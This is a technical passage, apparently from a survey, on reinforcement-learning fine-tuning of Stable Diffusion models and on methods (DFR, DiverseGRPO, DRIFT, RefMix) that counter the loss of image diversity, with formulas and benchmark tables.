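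Now suppose the unusual image is also wrong, so the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives ordinary advantages of 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. At κ = 3 the totals are 0.21, 0.21 and −0.41, so the correct images still score higher. Above about κ = 4.2, the wrong image would have the highest total. GARDO prevents this by applying its diversity factor only to positive advantages, whereas DFR relies on a suitable κ.

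The extra reward also counteracts the random drift that may have reduced the variety of DDPO's images. If a model makes two equally good kinds of octopus and one becomes more common by chance, images of that kind have more near-duplicates in their group, so their extra reward falls.

### Penalties that refer to the base model

Two of Passaro and colleagues' three penalties compare the fine-tuned model's images with the base model's. The third, the DreamSim penalty, doesn't use the base model. It favours an even split between photographs and watercolours even if the base model draws nine photographs for every watercolour.

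One uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard distance between two populations. In DFR it is

MMD² = average |x − y|ᶜ − ½ · average |x − x′|ᶜ − ½ · average |y − y′|ᶜ

where x and x′ are images from the fine-tuned model and y and y′ are images from the base model. Each image's extra reward is

e(x) = average |x − x′|ᶜ − average |x − y|ᶜ

The first part pushes the model's images apart, and the second pulls them toward the base model's. Suppose photographs and watercolours are at distance 1 from each other, and images of the same kind are at distance 0. MMD² is then the squared difference between the two models' shares of photographs, and a photograph's extra reward is the base model's share minus the fine-tuned model's. If fine-tuning has raised the share from 90% to 97%, each photograph gets −0.07 and each watercolour gets 0.07. If the share is still 90%, both get zero.

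The experiments use c = 1.75. At c = 2, the formula would compare only the average images of the two populations, not their spread. The program computes the distances directly on Stable Diffusion's latents, so this version needs no separate image network. It uses eight base-model images per prompt.

The other penalty is the Fréchet distance, the formula behind FID. With a single feature f, the extra reward is

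e = −2 (μ − μ_b) · f − (1 − σ_b/σ) · (f − μ)²

where μ and σ are the fine-tuned model's mean and standard deviation and μ_b and σ_b are the base model's. The first part corrects a shift in the average. If fine-tuning has halved the spread, σ_b/σ is 2 and the second part becomes +(f − μ)², which rewards images far from the average. This version uses three image networks and keeps running averages of their features, because 24 images are too few to estimate a large covariance matrix. It averages the covariance within each prompt, and with that choice the penalty is no longer convex, so the optimum may not be unique.

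### The algorithm

Algorithm 1 in the DFR paper adds a single step, the third below, to RAM:

1. Make 24 images for each prompt with a slowly updated copy of the current model.
2. Score them. Subtract the group's average and divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the whole training step. This gives A.
3. Compute e for each image, subtract the group's average, and add κ times the result to A.
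4. Blend each image with fresh noise at eight random times, and compute u = image − noise for each blend.
5. Move the current velocity v a small step toward v + β · (v_base − v) + λ · A · (u − v_copy), where v_copy is the velocity of the slowly updated copy and λ, the reward scale, is 100.

Step 5 still includes the anchor, as the β term. Passaro and colleagues keep it to stabilise training and limit drift. It is a loose substitute for a KL penalty, because RAM draws the times with probability proportional to 1 − t and so anchors the noisy early steps most, while the path KL under the memoryless schedule has a weight of t/(1 − t) and so weights the late steps most. Bergmeister and colleagues tried a similar weighting of the loss, with less weight on the early steps, and found that training became unstable.

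### GenEval and text rendering at matched reward

Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM at several values of β and with the three versions of DFR, using three random seeds each. They measured each run at the first checkpoint to reach a given score, using 256 test prompts. FID here measures the distance from the base model's images. The base model's DreamSim diversity was 0.302 on these prompts. A dash means the method didn't reach the score with every seed or wasn't tested at that score.

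| Method | FID at GenEval 0.95 | Diversity at 0.95 | FID at GenEval 0.96 | Diversity at 0.96 | Speed relative to Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 114.3 | 0.155 | – | – | 1 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144.4 | 0.109 | – | – | 24 |
| RAM, β = 1 | 132.9 | 0.163 | – | – | 52 |
| RAM, β = 2 | 117.0 | 0.170 | 119.9 | 0.174 | 57 |
| RAM, β = 3 | 113.2 | 0.184 | – | – | 44 |
| DFR with MMD, β = 2 | 111.2 | 0.200 | 110.8 | 0.196 | 41 |
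| DFR with Fréchet distance, β = 2 | 111.0 | 0.199 | 112.0 | 0.193 | 36 |
| DFR with DreamSim, β = 2 | 114.6 | 0.218 | 114.5 | 0.225 | 40 |

At 0.96, the DreamSim version had 29% more diversity than RAM. That is the largest gain in the paper, but this version was trained on DreamSim, which was also used to measure diversity. DFR trained on the DreamSim branch built on an image network called DINO, while Passaro and colleagues report results from the branch built on OpenCLIP. Both branches learned from the same kind of human similarity judgments. The MMD version's 13% gain is better evidence because that version used neither DreamSim nor any other image network in training.

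Even the best model lost a quarter of the base model's diversity. Flow-GRPO's released GenEval model lost about half, a measurement missing from the dispute over its KL penalty.

DFR's advantage was smaller at a GenEval score of 0.95, where RAM could use a stronger anchor. The MMD version had 9% more diversity than RAM with β = 3 but took 7% more training time. The difference in drift between them was within the variation between seeds. Raising β to 4 made RAM's GenEval score peak and then decline with every seed, and not every seed reached 0.95.

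For text rendering, the table compares runs at an accuracy of 0.96. The base model's diversity on these prompts was 0.258. The last column gives training time relative to RAM with β = 2.

| Method | FID | DreamSim diversity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAM, β = 2 | 219.1 | 0.128 | 1.00 |
| RAM, β = 4 | 138.0 | 0.185 | 1.85 |
| RAM, β = 5 | 136.8 | 0.192 | 2.05 |
| DFR with MMD, β = 4 | 124.9 | 0.197 | 2.50 |
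| DFR with Fréchet distance, β = 4 | 121.5 | 0.213 | 2.70 |
| DFR with DreamSim, β = 5 | 136.1 | 0.224 | 2.08 |

The versions behave as their formulas suggest. The DreamSim version pushes images apart without pulling them toward the base model, and it raised diversity by 17% over RAM at β = 5 without reducing drift. The Fréchet version reduced drift by 11% on FID and by 12% when Passaro and colleagues computed the same distance with DINOv2 features, but it took about a third longer to train than RAM at β = 5.

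DFR is an estimated 36 to 41 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Passaro and colleagues timed their runs against RAM at β = 1, then multiplied the result by the speedup of RAM over Flow-GRPO that Bergmeister and colleagues had published. The estimate is rough because the three RAM runs took 100, 160 and 210 updates to reach 0.95.

Adding more reward models didn't prevent the loss of diversity. Passaro and colleagues also tested a released DiffusionNFT model trained on GenEval as well as PickScore and related preference scores. Its ImageReward was 1.48, the highest of any model they tested, but its diversity was only 0.102.

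It is unclear whether DFR improves on KL penalties in general or only on the velocity anchor. In the first section's example with three kinds of image, suppose A, B and C are equally unlike one another. With the DreamSim penalty added at κ = 3 and β = 0.5, the exact optimum makes them 18%, 27% and 55% of the time. The mean reward is 1.92, and two random images are of different kinds with probability 0.59. An exact KL penalty alone, with β ≈ 0.8, gives the same mean reward and probability to two decimal places. A population penalty could help more when many images are equally good, but the example suggests that much of DFR's measured gain may come from compensating for the velocity anchor's poor approximation of the KL penalty.

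DFR also adds a second weight, κ. Passaro and colleagues used different values of κ for the two tasks and say that users must tune it together with β. They also note that pulling the generated images toward the base model's preserves that model's biases as well as its variety.

### Rewards for rare images

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards variety within a group, but it uses clusters instead of a formula for the whole population. It measures the DreamSim distances between the images for a prompt, sorts the images into clusters, and adds a bonus of √(N/n) to each image's score, where N is the group size and n is the size of the image's cluster. If 24 images fall into clusters of 20 and 4, the bonuses are 1.10 and 2.45 respectively. The method also replaces the usual KL penalty with a constraint that is strong in the early denoising steps and absent in the late ones,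 because the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the loss of variety when images shared their early steps. Together, the bonus and the constraint gave 13% to 18% more diversity than earlier methods at matched quality.

The bonus depends on where the clustering algorithm draws its boundaries. Two nearly identical images can get different bonuses if a boundary falls between them, and an image can gain by being strange as well as by being good. *DiverseGRPO* also uses DreamSim as one of its evaluation measures, so it has the same problem as the DreamSim version of DFR.

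DRIFT, from *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, gives each image a bonus equal to its average squared distance from the others in its group. With DreamSim's unit-length features, the squared distance is 2 − 2 · similarity, so after subtracting the group average, the bonus is twice DFR's DreamSim reward. DRIFT also generates more images than it needs and trains only on the subset whose scores are closest together. This discards images with extreme scores, because such images can speed up collapse.

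DRIFT still lost about a quarter of the base model's diversity in the PickScore comparison described earlier. *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) tested the selection rule separately, with DiffusionNFT on GenEval. Choosing 24 images from a pool two or three times as large improved both reward and diversity. The main drawback is having to generate extra images that are then discarded. In the same test, a bonus for unusual images increased diversity but lowered the reward.

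A perceptual entropy penalty also acts on the images directly, by constraining the spread of the finished images in the feature space of an image network. Reinforcement learning programs often protect variety by rewarding entropy, the spread of the model's random choices. This would achieve nothing with Flow-GRPO's sampler, because the noise schedule fixes the spread of every step, so the entropy stays the same even if every finished image is identical. Kim and colleagues note that the perceptual penalty adds another term that developers have to balance against the task reward.

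### RefMix, which changes the images that training starts from

None of these bonuses helps a kind of image that the model no longer makes. If a good kind of image has a share s of the model's output, the chance that it appears at least once in a group of N is

1 − (1 − s)ᴺ

A group of 24 images has a 71% chance of including at least one image of a kind that makes up 5% of the model's output. The chance falls to 21% for a share of 1%, and to 2% for a share of 0.1%. As fine-tuning makes a kind of image rarer, that kind appears in fewer groups and training does less to preserve it, so it can become rarer still.

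RefMix therefore changes how the program makes the training images. For 18 of the 24 images in each group, the base model runs about the first 10% of the sampling steps and the current model runs the rest. The current model makes the other six images alone. Scoring and training then proceed as usual. This resembles ImageReFL's switch between models, but RefMix uses the mixed images as training data. Making the mixed images requires no extra network runs and, with LoRA, no second copy of the model.

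Kim and colleagues added RefMix to three methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With RAM on GenEval, the score rose from 0.822 to 0.837 and DINOv3 diversity rose 71%, from 0.059 to 0.101. These runs lasted only 30 updates and their scores were far below the 0.97 that Bergmeister and colleagues reached, so they don't show how much diversity RefMix would keep at higher scores. On text rendering with DiffusionNFT, DINOv3 diversity rose, but LPIPS diversity, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score all fell slightly.

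Those comparisons also give RefMix an advantage at sampling time, since its models start each test image with the base model and the ordinary models don't. Kim and colleagues therefore used the base model to start the images for both. On GenEval with DiffusionNFT, RefMix had 44% more diversity at the reward the ordinary model reached on its own.

They also tested whether stored images from the base model would work as well. For each training prompt, they generated 48 images in advance and mixed 18 of them into each group. With DiffusionNFT, the GenEval score fell from 0.718 to 0.334, and text-rendering accuracy fell from 0.933 to zero. As the current model improved, the stored images scored worse by comparison, so their advantages increasingly reflected which model had made them. The stored images also became harder for the current model to fit. RefMix avoids both problems because the current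 model finishes every image.

The weakness appears when the fine-tuned network has to work alone. Without the base model's early steps at sampling time, the RefMix models were less varied than the ordinary ones on all three tasks:

| Task, with DiffusionNFT | Reward, ordinary | Reward, RefMix | Diversity, ordinary | Diversity, RefMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.41 | 22.42 | 0.093 | 0.085 |
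| GenEval | 0.718 | 0.769 | 0.100 | 0.076 |
| Text rendering | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.102 | 0.069 |

RefMix seems to train the network to finish a wider range of layouts well, as long as the base model still supplies those layouts. It evidently doesn't stop the network itself from collapsing.
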